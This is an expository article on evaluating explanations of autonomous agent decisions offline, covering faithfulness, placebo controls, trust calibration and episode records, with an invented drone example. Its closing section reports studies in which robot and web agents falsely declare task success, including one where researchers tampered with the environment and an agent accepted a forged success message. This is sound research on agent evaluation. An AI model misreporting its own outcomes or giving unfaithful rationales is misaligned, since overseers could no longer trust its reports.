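# Evaluating explanations of autonomous agent decisions without live operator studies

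## Agent decisions, their explanations, and evaluation without operators

Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) try to present the behaviour of software in terms people can understand. For most of the past decade they worked on explaining single predictions, such as why a model turned down a loan application. Autonomous agents are harder to explain because they pursue a task by choosing actions one after another, and each action changes the situation in which they choose the next. The operator, who supervises the agent, can accept an action, override it or stop the agent, and a good explanation helps the operator choose well among these options.

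The obvious way to test an explanation is to give it to operators and see what they do with it. Many people who build or judge agents cannot do this, but they do have the agent's logs, often a simulator, and sometimes published data from other researchers' experiments with people. An offline measure is a score computed from such material, or from models, without new human participants. Offline measures can settle some questions about an explanation but not others, and distinguishing between them requires a few definitions.

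### Agents, episodes and logs

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) divides an agent built on a large language model into parts that work in a loop. Perception converts the raw observation into a form the model can process. Memory carries information over from earlier steps. Reasoning combines the two into a decision, with or without written steps, and the environment then executes the action and returns a new observation. Monitoring compares the result with what the agent predicted. The memory at step t is hₜ = u(hₜ₋₁, xₜ) and the action is aₜ = π(hₜ, xₜ), where xₜ is the processed observation and π is the policy, the rule that picks actions. Actions are hard to explain largely because memory depends on its own previous value, so the reason for an action at step 40 can be something the agent observed at step 3.

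An episode is one complete run of an agent at a task, from start to outcome. For language-model agents, *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) describes an episode as the instructions, the question, and a repeating series of thought, action and observation that ends when the agent answers or runs out of steps. A log is the surrounding software's record of the observations and actions. The thoughts are not part of the log, even when a program stores them in the same file, because the agent writes them itself. An episode is evaluated when something other than the agent, such as a sensor, a test program or a human inspector, has scored its outcome.

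A classifier maps one input to one output, y = f(x), and the usual explanation identifies the parts of x that most affected y. The widely used methods SHAP and LIME do this by giving each input feature a score. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) contrast this with an agent's trajectory, τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …), a chain of internal states, actions and observations that succeeds or fails as a whole. Explaining a trajectory means explaining why the agent took a particular action at a particular step, given its alternatives and the effects of its earlier actions. Agents that maximise expected future reward are harder to explain because the explanation must turn a single number, the expected reward, into an account of later steps.

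Chaduvula and colleagues also tried the older methods on agents. On an ordinary classification task, feature scores gave stable rankings (a rank correlation of 0.86). On two agent benchmarks, the same methods could show which broad kinds of behaviour were associated with success across many runs, but they did not reliably identify the rule that the agent broke in a particular failed run. A language model found such breaches by checking each full execution trace against a list of behavioural rules, without seeing the outcome. It flagged inconsistent state tracking 2.7 times more often in failed runs, and Chaduvula and colleagues report an associated 49% drop in the probability of success. They write that the inconsistency "reduces" success, but this kind of comparison cannot establish cause, because an agent that is doing badly for some other reason may also lose track of state.

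### An invented example: the drone that turns back

In this invented example, an inspection drone is partway through one leg of its route, with its battery at 38% and the wind rising. It turns back instead of finishing the leg, and the operator must decide whether to accept this decision or order the drone to continue.

The operator might receive either of two explanations. Rationale R is that the wind made the leg unsafe. Explanation E is a list of 40 earlier flights in similar conditions, 20 that turned back and 20 that carried on, with the outcome of each.

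R is short and may well be true. E takes longer to read, but readers can look up each of its 40 flights in an archive. This advantage is limited, because a program could assemble E after the turn by searching the archive for flights that support the decision. Only a test on the drone's decision process can show whether the 40 flights affected what it did.

### Reasons written afterwards and reasons drawn from the record

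A post-hoc rationale is a reason that a system produces after the action, and it may have played no part in the decision. Automated rationale generation is an early example. Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, define a rationale as an explanation that justifies an action the way a human would, and they openly state that it need not reveal how the agent decided.

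The researchers had sixty people play the arcade game Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then a river on floating logs. The game paused after each move while the player explained it aloud, and speech recognition turned the words into text. The researchers collected over 2,000 moves with explanations and trained a neural network on them to translate a game state and an action into a sentence, such as "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log." Then 128 other people watched five short videos and rated the sentences on confidence in the character, human-likeness, adequacy as a justification, and understandability. The network's sentences scored well above sentences picked at random from the collection and below the best human ones.

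The design shows that such ratings can have little to do with an agent. The moves in the videos came from human players, so the network generated reasons for decisions that no software agent had made. In a second study, with 65 people, the researchers compared a version of the network that received the whole board as input with one that received only a 7-by-7 window around the frog, which is about as much as a learning agent needs to play well. Asked which version made them more confident in the agent, 48 people chose the whole-board version and 15 chose the other. The more popular rationales could therefore mention cars and logs that an agent limited to the window would never have observed. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that they accept a less accurate view of the decision in exchange for speed and readability, and they suggest adding other explanations where someone needs a technical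 account.

Reasoning that an agent writes before it acts can influence the action. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, gave two language models a small file-system task. Messages identified which file's lock had toggled but never gave its new value, so the agent had to work out the current locks from its history. Most of the reduction in forbidden commands came from reasoning that the agent wrote at the moment of action. When the researchers supplied reasoning from a history that differed in one lock value, the agent acted on that text even when it contradicted the agent's own history. This is direct evidence that the text influenced the action, though only in two models on one task. Text written after the action could not pass the same test, because it comes too late to affect what the agent did.

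An episode-grounded explanation supports an action by citing evaluated episodes and their outcomes. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) describes a similar approach in a memory for language-model agents. A language model reviews a recorded successful run and lists the key decisions, supporting each with what happened next in that run, which is meant to show that the choice was necessary for success. The lists are used to guide later runs rather than inform an operator, but they also link decisions to their recorded consequences. A single run is weak evidence that a choice was necessary, because it contains no case of the agent choosing otherwise. In the invented drone case, E at least includes flights where each option was chosen.

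### Five properties that can come apart

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation states the grounds that actually produced the decision. Plausibility is the degree to which it sounds right to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against conflating the two. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. If it is not the model's reasoning, a more convincing explanation does the defendant more harm.

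R would be plausible but unfaithful if a battery rule had triggered the hypothetical drone's turn and the wind had played no part. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. If a faulty sensor had reported a gust and the drone had turned because of that reading, an explanation citing the gust would be faithful, but an operator standing in still air would find it absurd.

Some evidence suggests that plausibility and faithfulness tend to rise together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) scored the explanations of several language models for plausibility, with GPT-4o as the judge, and for faithfulness by activation patching, a technique that changes a model's internal values to see what effect they have. The two scores correlated positively on both datasets, in a small sample. However, the study compared models, and the larger and better-tuned ones gave better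 explanations generally. The correlation is therefore little reason to believe that a particular explanation is faithful because it sounds right.

Transparency is how much of the agent's relevant record an explanation discloses in a form that someone can check. Evaluators have to measure it against the log, because an agent's own report can leave out most of what it did. Comprehension is a person's ability to use an explanation to predict or correctly judge the agent's behaviour. A printout of the drone's entire log would be fully transparent, but an operator with thirty seconds to decide could not use it.

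Comprehension can also exist without faithfulness, at least for a while. If wind drains the battery and a battery rule causes the turns, an operator who believes R will predict the drone's behavior correctly on every windy day, but will be wrong on the first calm day with a weak battery. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a more extreme case, in which a system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users soon do better at their task because highlighted words accompany correct answers, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model decided.

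Trust calibration is the match between how far a person relies on an agent and how reliable the agent is in that situation. The idea comes from research on industrial and transport automation. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability, and reliance as the behaviour that may follow. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Their example of overtrust is the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not intervene while a malfunctioning navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of distrust is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Lee and See apply calibration to the attitude, but the definition here applies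 it to reliance because logs can record whether a person accepted or overrode an agent's decision, but not the person's attitude.

The words "in that situation" matter because an operator can accept the right number of decisions but the wrong ones. If the invented drone makes ten decisions, nine of them right, and the operator accepts nine, the rates match. But the operator may have accepted the one bad decision and overridden a good one. Lee and See use the term "specificity" for trust that follows the particular function and moment. An average over the whole system can hide a lack of specificity.

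Comprehension does not guarantee calibration. An operator who can predict every turn the drone will make may not know how often turning back was the better choice. An operator can also be well calibrated without understanding much about the system. According to Lee and See, trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for anyone to understand completely, and a long record of good and bad outcomes may be enough to keep reliance at about the right level.

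### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations by how closely they match the real situation. An application-grounded evaluation has real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the system's help, and compares the system's explanations with ones people write. For the drone, trained operators would supervise flights, some with R and some with E.

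A human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people on a task simple enough for lay participants. They may choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and must predict the system's output, whether or not that output is correct. For example, someone who had read E might have to predict what the drone does at 60% battery in the same wind. In counterfactual simulation, they must say what would have to change to produce a different output.

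A functionally-grounded evaluation has no human participants and uses a formal property, such as how few features a model uses, as a proxy for quality. Offline measures fall into this category. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this kind of evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy, but they also allow it when a method is immature or an experiment on people would be unethical. Validation matters because the word counts of R and E, for example, are not evidence that operators understand the shorter one better unless someone has tested short explanations against long ones in a comparable task.

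Some offline measures imitate the human-grounded level by giving the explanation to a stand-in reader, a trained predictor or language model that performs a task taken from experiments on people, such as forward simulation. Because no person performs the task, the result remains a proxy. The test also needs a control explanation to show what the real content adds. The control can be no text, an empty text, or a text with mismatched episodes. If the stand-in reader predicts the drone's behaviour as well from 40 unrelated flights as from the 40 in E, the choice of flights has contributed nothing.

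Faithfulness is the exception. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement has no place in measuring it, because people cannot see the process an explanation claims to describe and so can rate only its plausibility. Better performance by users does not establish faithfulness either, as the punctuation case shows. A team without operators therefore loses nothing when it tests faithfulness in their sense, and loses little when it tests transparency, which mainly involves comparing a text with a log. Comprehension and trust calibration are facts about people, so an offline score for either is always a proxy for something nobody has observed.

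### How rare human validation is

Working without operators is the normal condition of the field, though nobody knows exactly how normal. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested human evaluation. The researchers read those 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 had run some kind of human study and 109 had not. The 128 make up 0.7% of the whole. (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, gives 126 in its own account; the paper has 128 throughout.)

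The 0.7% is best read as a minimum. Nobody read the other 18,001 papers, and the published search string includes phrases like "user evaluation" and "user interview" but omits "user study", a common name for this kind of experiment. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 explainable-AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. Smaller surveys that Suh and colleagues cite found higher rates, one in five among 300 papers from leading conferences and 8 of 25 among papers on explainable reinforcement learning, the branch closest to agents. Suh and colleagues also point out that even a tenfold error in their search would raise the figure only to 7%. At all of these rates, most papers that offer explanations have not tested them on people.

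Existing user studies are often weak. According to Pičulin and colleagues, most of the 607 lack reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, and a comparison with a baseline or placebo explanations, and they poorly represent real users in a real setting. Of the 128 papers in the Scopus sample, 13 did not report how many people took part. Some used two or three experts, many recruited college students, and many asked blunt questions, such as whether the participant found the method explainable, yes or no. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) calls user-based validation indispensable and criticizes researchers' reuse of questionable protocols, which makes findings hard to compare. These faults carry over to offline work when a team validates a proxy against published human data. For example, data from a study without a placebo cannot show whether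 people responded to the content of an explanation or merely to having one.

### Why operators may be unavailable

The most ordinary reason to evaluate without operators is that studies with people take time and resources. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that even simple experiments need time, money and ethics approvals, and AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes user studies on realistic tasks as time-consuming. Qualified participants may also be scarce. Suh and colleagues concede that it is hard to assemble domain experts, especially ones who did not help build the system, and supervisors of inspection drones are harder to find than students.

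Some tests would be dangerous. To learn whether operators wrongly override the invented drone, a team would have to let them send it into rising wind on a 38% battery. A simulator removes the danger but also makes the decision feel less real. Early in the design, a study may not be worth an expert's time, because the wording of E and the rule that selects its 40 flights change from week to week.

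Suh and colleagues acknowledge these difficulties but do not accept them as excuses. They compare an untested explanation method to a drug that a company sells on the basis of simulations and mouse trials. Pičulin and colleagues blame overreliance on functional evaluation for the field's poor understanding of the value of its methods. Some evidence supports this view. In user studies that AIhub describes, popular explanation methods failed to improve people's performance on the tasks that had motivated those methods. When the Lincoln Laboratory team presented its count at a conference, a researcher in disability studies told them that developers often test tools for blind people on a sighted person in a blindfold. Using a language model to read E in place of a drone operator is a similar substitution, and evaluators who do this should provide some evidence that the model reads E as an operator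 would.

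## Stating what the explanation is claimed to do

Nobody can test the statement that E, the list of 40 flights in the invented drone case, is a good explanation, because it doesn't specify who reads E, what they need it for, or what E should be better than. A testable claim has five parts: the reader, the decision the reader faces, the comparison, the measure, and the result that would refute it. For the drone, a first attempt could be that operators deciding whether to accept or override the turn choose the option with the better outcome more often with E than with R, the one-line wind rationale. An equal or lower rate with E would refute this claim.

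Changing any part of the claim can change the answer. An engineer who reads the same 40 flights to find a faulty wind sensor may get nothing from them. Unless a team states in advance what result would refute the claim, it can count any finding as a success. If operators decide no better with E, for example, the team can still report that the operators liked it. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) includes falsifiable claims in its checklist for explainability papers. It cites an earlier review in which one paper in three had only anecdotes as evidence.

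### Why a claim needs a use

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, argue that an explanation is valuable only to the extent that it improves someone's decisions. They ask evaluators to write down the explanation's intended use as a decision problem, which consists of the actions open to the reader, the possible states of the world, a score for each action in each state, and the probability of each state before the reader learns anything.

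Their example is a physician deciding whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and skipping it scores a fixed ε between 0 and 1. If the physician estimates the probability of disease as p, the biopsy's expected score is p, so it is the better choice when p is greater than ε. With ε at 0.5, an explanation that raises p from 0.7 to 0.9 does not change the decision, but one that raises p from 0.45 to 0.55 does.

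In the invented drone example, the actions are accepting the turn and ordering the drone on, and the uncertain state is whether the battery would last. The team must also decide how many wasted trips are as bad as one lost drone, because otherwise it cannot know which errors E should prevent. When the scores are uncertain, Guo and colleagues suggest considering every scoring rule in a class and taking the worst case.

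They also prove that an explanation computed only from a model's input and prediction cannot help an ideal reader who has both and knows how often each situation leads to each outcome. Anyone who claims that such an explanation helps people is therefore assuming that people miss something in the input, and should say what they miss. E would not help the ideal reader either, because that reader already knows these frequencies. Someone who claims that E helps operators can state that an operator who has never seen the archive does not know them.

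Guo and colleagues reanalysed published experiments on two tasks. When people had to spot deceptive hotel reviews, highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. When people judged whether product reviews were positive, four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by at most 2 points. People were poor at spotting deception unaided, whereas most of the sentiment explanations contained almost no information that people had not already used. The experiments differed in other ways too, but they give little reason to expect a result from one task to hold on another. Hullman adds in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* that when a study finds no benefit, researchers often cannot tell whether the explanation was bad or whether no explanation could have helped on that task.

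Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly argue that researchers across the field have developed methods faster than the definitions and tests needed to judge them. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. The model classified 77% of the papers as proposing a new method, 56% as claiming to test faithfulness, and 11% as formally defining an objective for the explanation. These figures are approximate, since the researchers checked only 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. About three-quarters had found explanations at least moderately helpful, but 44% did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

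Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainability has no clear signal of progress, unlike deep learning, whose predictions measurably improved. This is their answer to the objection that deep learning also advanced by trial and error, well ahead of its theory.

### The case for properties that hold for any reader

Guo and colleagues go further and say faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to improve understanding. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider it rarely sufficient but usually necessary, because an explanation presented as reflecting a model must be consistent with that model. They make an exception for users who only want to know whether to rely on a particular output.

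The best argument for testing whether an explanation gives the real cause is that it may be used in an audit. If the hypothetical drone crashes, an investigator may want to know why it turned back on earlier flights. An explanation that misstates the cause is wrong for the investigator even if it helped every operator who read it. When the team stores E, it also cannot know whether an insurer, a regulator or an engineer will read it later, or what that reader will have to decide. The team can test whether the 40 flights affected the turn without knowing either.

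Readers of Hullman's post described other purposes for explanations that a task score can miss. One pointed out that a radiologist who is responsible for a decision may refuse a black box, however accurate, and may need an explanation to review the machine's reasoning. Another imagined an AI counsellor that advises a student against physics because she would probably regret it. If it explains that the department mistreats women, she may enrol out of indignation, acting on values the score left out. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the decision problem is misspecified.

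Counting audit as a use of explanations resolves much of this dispute. An investigator also has to make a decision under uncertainty, in this case about the process inside the agent. An unfaithful explanation is useless or harmful for that decision, so the purpose-first argument also implies that explanations for audit must be faithful. The remaining disagreement is about readers who can't yet be identified. Task-independent tests have an advantage for these readers, because a test of usefulness needs a task.

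According to Moshkovitz and colleagues, researchers test faithfulness by randomising the model, perturbing its inputs or retraining it, and an explanation method can pass one of these tests and fail another. A claim of faithfulness must therefore specify the comparison, the measure and the result that would refute it, but it can leave out the reader and the reader's decision.

### An order of claims

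People who call an explanation good may mean any of six things, listed here from the weakest claim to the strongest. All the examples come from the invented drone case.

| Claim | For the drone | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The cited facts are true | The 40 flights took place and ended as E states | The log of a cited flight shows a different outcome |
| They affected the decision | The drone's choice depended on these flights | The drone makes the same choice whichever flights it retrieves |
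| They contain information useful for a task | The flights help to tell good turns from bad ones | A well-trained predictor judges turns no better with the flights than without |
| People can extract it | Operators judge turns better after reading E | Operators judge turns equally well without E |
| People rely on the agent more appropriately | Operators accept more good turns and override more bad ones | Operators accept and override the same turns as before |
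| Outcomes improve | The team loses fewer drones and completes more inspections | Losses and completed inspections stay the same |

Support for one claim does not carry over to the next, because each claim adds something the earlier test did not examine. Checking E against the archive shows that the flights are real, but the program could have retrieved them after the turn. Even if the flights caused the turn, they may be a poor guide to whether it was right, for instance because all 40 used an older battery. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a faithful explanation that identifies exactly what would have changed a model's decision, but is useless to anyone who wants a different result because it names something a person cannot alter, such as age.

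Readers can also fail to use the information an explanation gives them. In another test, Guo and colleagues trained two models, one on data that included toxic comments and one on data without them. A language model simulating a human reader saw a text and up to five of one model's most important internal features, and had to say whether that model was trained on the toxic comments. Three features contained nearly all the information an ideal reader could use, but they raised the simulated reader's accuracy by only 2 percentage points. Five features raised it by 4.

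Operators who fully understand E may still order the drone to continue because their employer pays per completed inspection. Others may make better decisions but, over 40 flights, spend so long reading that the battery runs down. A meta-analysis that Guo and colleagues cite found that explanations did not significantly improve the quality of AI-assisted decisions.

Evidence that an explanation helps operators does not show that it describes what affected the agent's decision. For example, a forecast could help operators judge a drone's turns even if the drone never received it. Outcomes can also improve because operators slow down when there is something to read, whatever the text contains.

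### Control explanations

The choice of comparison determines which of these accounts a test can rule out. Comparison with readers who get no explanation shows whether the same result would have happened anyway, but it doesn't rule out an effect from merely receiving something, which can be real. FCAI's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* describes research in which the belief alone improved performance, and a researcher there suspects that many studies without placebo controls have favoured AI systems.

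A placebo explanation has the form of an explanation but gives the reader no new information. The idea goes back to Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. An experimenter asked each of 120 people at a university copying machine for permission to go first. Some heard only the request, some also heard the empty reason "because I have to make copies", and some heard a real reason, that the experimenter was in a rush. When the favour was small, 60% agreed without a reason, 93% with the empty reason and 94% with the real one. When it was large, 24% agreed with or without the empty reason, and 42% agreed with the real one.

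This famous result is weak evidence. Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, notes that the groups asked for a small favour had only 15 or 16 people each. Across all the requests, the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%, a difference of 12.5 points with a standard error of about 11. He also found a partial replication from 1985 that did not reproduce the effect.

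*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to software. Thirty people used a mock nutrition app to plan meals for a mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanation, ten got a real one, and ten got a placebo, such as being told that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Nobody in the first group chose the salad, but four people in each of the other two groups did. Median trust ratings were also mostly higher in those two groups. The samples were too small for more than a description, but a placebo control should catch this pattern, in which people follow advice more often after an explanation that tells them nothing about it.

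In a larger experiment, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people choose the best age to start claiming US Social Security benefits. After each practice choice, one group read a real explanation, such as that a person with a long lifespan should file later to receive higher monthly payments. A second group read a placebo, which said only that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run, and a third read nothing. In a later test without explanations, the average error was 2.52 years for the group given real explanations, 3.05 for the placebo group and 2.87 for the group given none. Real explanations clearly beat placebos, but their advantage over no explanation was not significant on this measure (p = 0.073), although it was significant for the bonus people earned. People were equally satisfied with the agent whether its explanations were real or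 placebos, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the difference.

Poor explanations can also reduce trust. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to tell winning Eurovision songs from losing ones with an AI's help. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none. Since poor explanations can raise or lower trust, an evaluator has to measure the placebo effect each time instead of subtracting a standard amount.

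For the invented drone, the placebo should be as long as E and have the same layout, but only restate what the operator can already see. If E beats it, the result isn't due to the text's length or to having a text at all. The list could still help for a general reason, such as showing that most flights in the archive end safely. To rule this out, the evaluator replaces the listed flights with 40 real ones from the wrong situation, such as calm days with a full battery.

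Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used this kind of control with language models as the readers. The models judged the size of the error in each of 60 forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. They were right 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 47.9% with the correct one and 45.8% with one written for a different week. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 respectively. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, not its content, raised confidence. The results are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it, because the rise in confidence with mismatched explanations was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.051).

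The hotel-review experiment also had a control of this type. Guo and colleagues report that highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points, while the real highlights raised it by 10, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Without the random highlights, a reader would have credited all 10 points to the choice of words.

Shymanski and colleagues consider random or misleading explanations generally unsuitable as a baseline. Caution is warranted because flights from calm days could mislead an operator in rising wind, and E would then look better only because the control did harm. Keeping the group with no explanation in the test would reveal that harm, because the mismatched flights would score below it.

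R is more a competing explanation than a control, because it has content of its own. Comparing E with R tests whether an explanation that takes fewer resources to produce would work as well. If so, the archive adds nothing for that reader and that decision, though an auditor may still want it.

### Fixing the test in advance

Offline tests are easy to repeat, so a team can try several measures, thresholds and sets of flights and report the combination that favours E. Gelman describes the same danger in the copying-machine study, where the sample was small and noisy, many comparisons were possible, and the theory could explain almost any result. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, advises researchers to register their plans online before they begin. An offline team can do the same by locking a dated file that lists the five parts of the claim, the controls,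 the number of situations and the analysis.

The plan should state the smallest difference that would matter and the range that counts as no difference. Shymanski and colleagues treated average errors within half a year of each other as equivalent. Lukassen and colleagues set a range of roughly 5 percentage points either way, and would call an effect negligible only if it had a 95% probability of falling within that range. In one comparison the probability was 34.8%. Their conclusion that explanations do not improve accuracy is too strong, because the data do not rule out a modest benefit.

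Held-out situations are ones nobody used when designing E, its wording or the rule that selects its flights. Evaluators should separate them from the design situations by day or site, because flights an hour apart share much of their weather, and a random split would put near-copies in both sets.

Explanations should be scored separately on unusual situations. Lukassen and colleagues altered their data so that past consumption no longer fitted the season, then asked language models whether each forecast was reliable. The models caught 30% of the unreliable forecasts when they were given no explanations, but only 15% when they were given them. The explanations did not cause this harm on ordinary weeks, so a test set without altered weeks would not have revealed it.

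### Two claims about the drone

Offline work can test an invented claim like this one. A fixed version of a language model reads E and either accepts the drone's turn or orders the drone to continue. Over 400 held-out situations, the model picks the option with the better simulated outcome at least 5 percentage points more often than when it reads records of 40 real flights from unrelated conditions. The claim stands if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies above 5 points, fails if the whole interval lies below, and is otherwise undecided. The model must also do better with E than with no text, because the difference could arise from the unrelated flights misleading it.

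Suppose the model is right in 82% of 400 situations with E and 70% with the unrelated flights. If the two sets of answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.82 × 0.18/400 + 0.70 × 0.30/400), or about 3 points. The interval runs from about 6 to 18 points, which supports the claim. With only 40 situations, the same percentages would give an interval from about −7 to 31 points, and the claim would remain undecided. A success would show that the flights in E contain information useful for this decision, to the extent that the simulator is accurate, and that one language model can extract it.

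Offline work cannot test the claim that trained operators who read E during live flights will override fewer good turns and accept fewer bad ones than operators who read R. Equal or higher error rates with E would refute the claim, but measuring them requires operators who have read E, and the existing logs include none. The team should still write this claim into the same file, with its own threshold and controls. Anyone who later gains access to operators can then run the test as planned, and nobody can present the language model's score as the result of that test.

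## Recording and scoring past episodes

In the invented drone case, explanation E can include only information that was recorded during its 40 flights. If the archive holds only a position track and a landing time, E cannot include what the wind sensor measured or whether the drone finished its inspection. A team has to choose what to record long before it knows what an operator or an investigator will ask.

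### What a record must hold

Each record needs seven parts. The drone entries are invented.

| Part of the record | Drone example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Observations available at the time | Battery 38%, gust reading 9 m/s | Evaluators judge the turn by facts the drone did not have |
| Options considered | Turn back, carry on or land nearby, with the drone's score for each | Nobody knows which alternatives the drone passed over |
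| Action | Turned back at 14:02:07 | Nobody can match the outcome to a choice |
| Agent version | Flight software 3.2 and its settings | Flights under an old policy pass for evidence about the new one |
| Environment conditions | Wind from a mast on the site, temperature, payload | Calm and windy flights look alike |
| Outcome | Landed undamaged, leg not inspected | E has no result to report |
| Scorer | Landing sensor and a technician, with dates | Readers cannot tell a measurement from the drone's own claim |

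Observations and conditions need separate entries because the drone acts on its sensor reading, which may differ from the actual wind. With both recorded, an evaluator can recognise a turn that made sense given a false reading. The software also has to store the agent's options when it chooses, because asking the agent for them afterwards produces another post-hoc rationale.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) drafts an open standard for the robot equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot alter what the robot does. The format has fields for battery level, camera frames, motor commands, actual motor positions, and a decision code with a reason. Among the fields for operational data, only the robot's clock time and a checksum are compulsory, so a robot could comply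 without recording why it acted. The robot's version number is also optional. The draft has no dedicated field for rejected options or for a scored outcome, although manufacturers can define their own fields.

When the storage is full, the recorder overwrites its oldest records. This suits an accident investigator, who mostly wants the last minutes, but it would slowly erase an archive of episodes unless the team copied each episode elsewhere when it ended. The checksum detects accidental damage but gives little protection against deliberate changes, because the draft specifies a non-cryptographic hash, and anyone who edits a record can compute a new one. A team that expects outsiders to check E against the archive should sign its records or deposit copies with someone else.

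The agent's version includes its model names, sampling settings and any archive it consults, as well as its release number. In *HODAgent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a language-model agent that controls humanoid service robots. They logged the inputs and outputs of each model call but not every model name and sampling setting, so they had to reconstruct the settings from a frozen configuration. A team that changes its configuration every week could not do this. If an agent looks up past episodes before it acts, its behaviour can also change whenever the archive grows, so the record should identify the state of the archive at the time of the lookup.

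### Routing the information to one component

A robot's information is usually spread across several programs, such as separate ones for reading the sensors, planning and driving the motors. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes sending all of it to a "Central Executive", which contains the decision-making agent and a component called the Explainer. The agent turns sensor data into logical statements called beliefs, and follows one of a set of prewritten plans until new information triggers another. The Explainer stores the raw sensor data, the corresponding beliefs, and which plan they triggered and why. Other modules may exchange messages directly to avoid a bottleneck, as long as the Central Executive receives the same messages at the same time.

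In one example, a rover measures radiation in a store of nuclear waste drums. On its way from waypoint A to waypoint B, it detects an obstacle and goes to waypoint C instead. If the operator asks why, the Explainer already has the sensor data, the belief that there is an obstacle, and the change of plan. It could also show the operator an image of the obstacle to check. An inspector might ask why the rover cannot go to a point close to a drum. The Explainer then has the agent evaluate the instruction without carrying it out, and reports what blocked it. A team could use this kind of evaluation to fill in the options in an episode record.

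Luckcuck and colleagues present a vision and leave its implementation to future work, so there is no evidence yet of how well the routing handles a working robot's data. The stored material also shows only how the agent arrived at a choice, so information about whether the choice turned out well has to come from another source.

An agent that consults its own record breaks the rule that data flow only one way, a further difficulty that Winfield and colleagues mention in a footnote. A robot would break the rule by answering "Why did you just do that?" from its own black box, and an agent that retrieves past flights before each decision would break it constantly. Keeping two copies of the record solves this. The agent reads a working copy, and evaluators check explanations against a sealed copy that the agent can neither read nor change.

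### Why the agent must not score itself

An agent's claim that it succeeded is poor evidence that it did. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 30 robot manipulation tasks. The researchers computed success from the logged physical trajectory and withheld the result from the agent. Reaching the goal did not end an episode, so the agent had to decide when it had finished, and the researchers could compare its claim with the computed result. Agents using recent frontier models frequently declared success despite observable failures.

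Web agents also report success on tasks they have failed. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), researchers tampered with the environment while agents worked. Four of the six text-based agents declared completion in at least 99% of these runs, and 54% to 85% of the runs they declared complete had failed. One agent submitted a product return, received a forged message that the request had succeeded, and stopped without checking the order status. An outside scorer that read only this message would have been wrong too. Scoring therefore needs evidence from a separate source, such as the order page or, for the invented drone, a technician who inspects the airframe.

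Agents also sometimes complete a task without reporting it. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) describes a model that met the physical goal in 399 episodes but failed to report completion in 201 of them, mostly because it kept navigating. Another model had only 4 unreported completions. Because agents both overreport and underreport success, and the errors vary so much between models, no standard correction can infer outcomes from an agent's claims.

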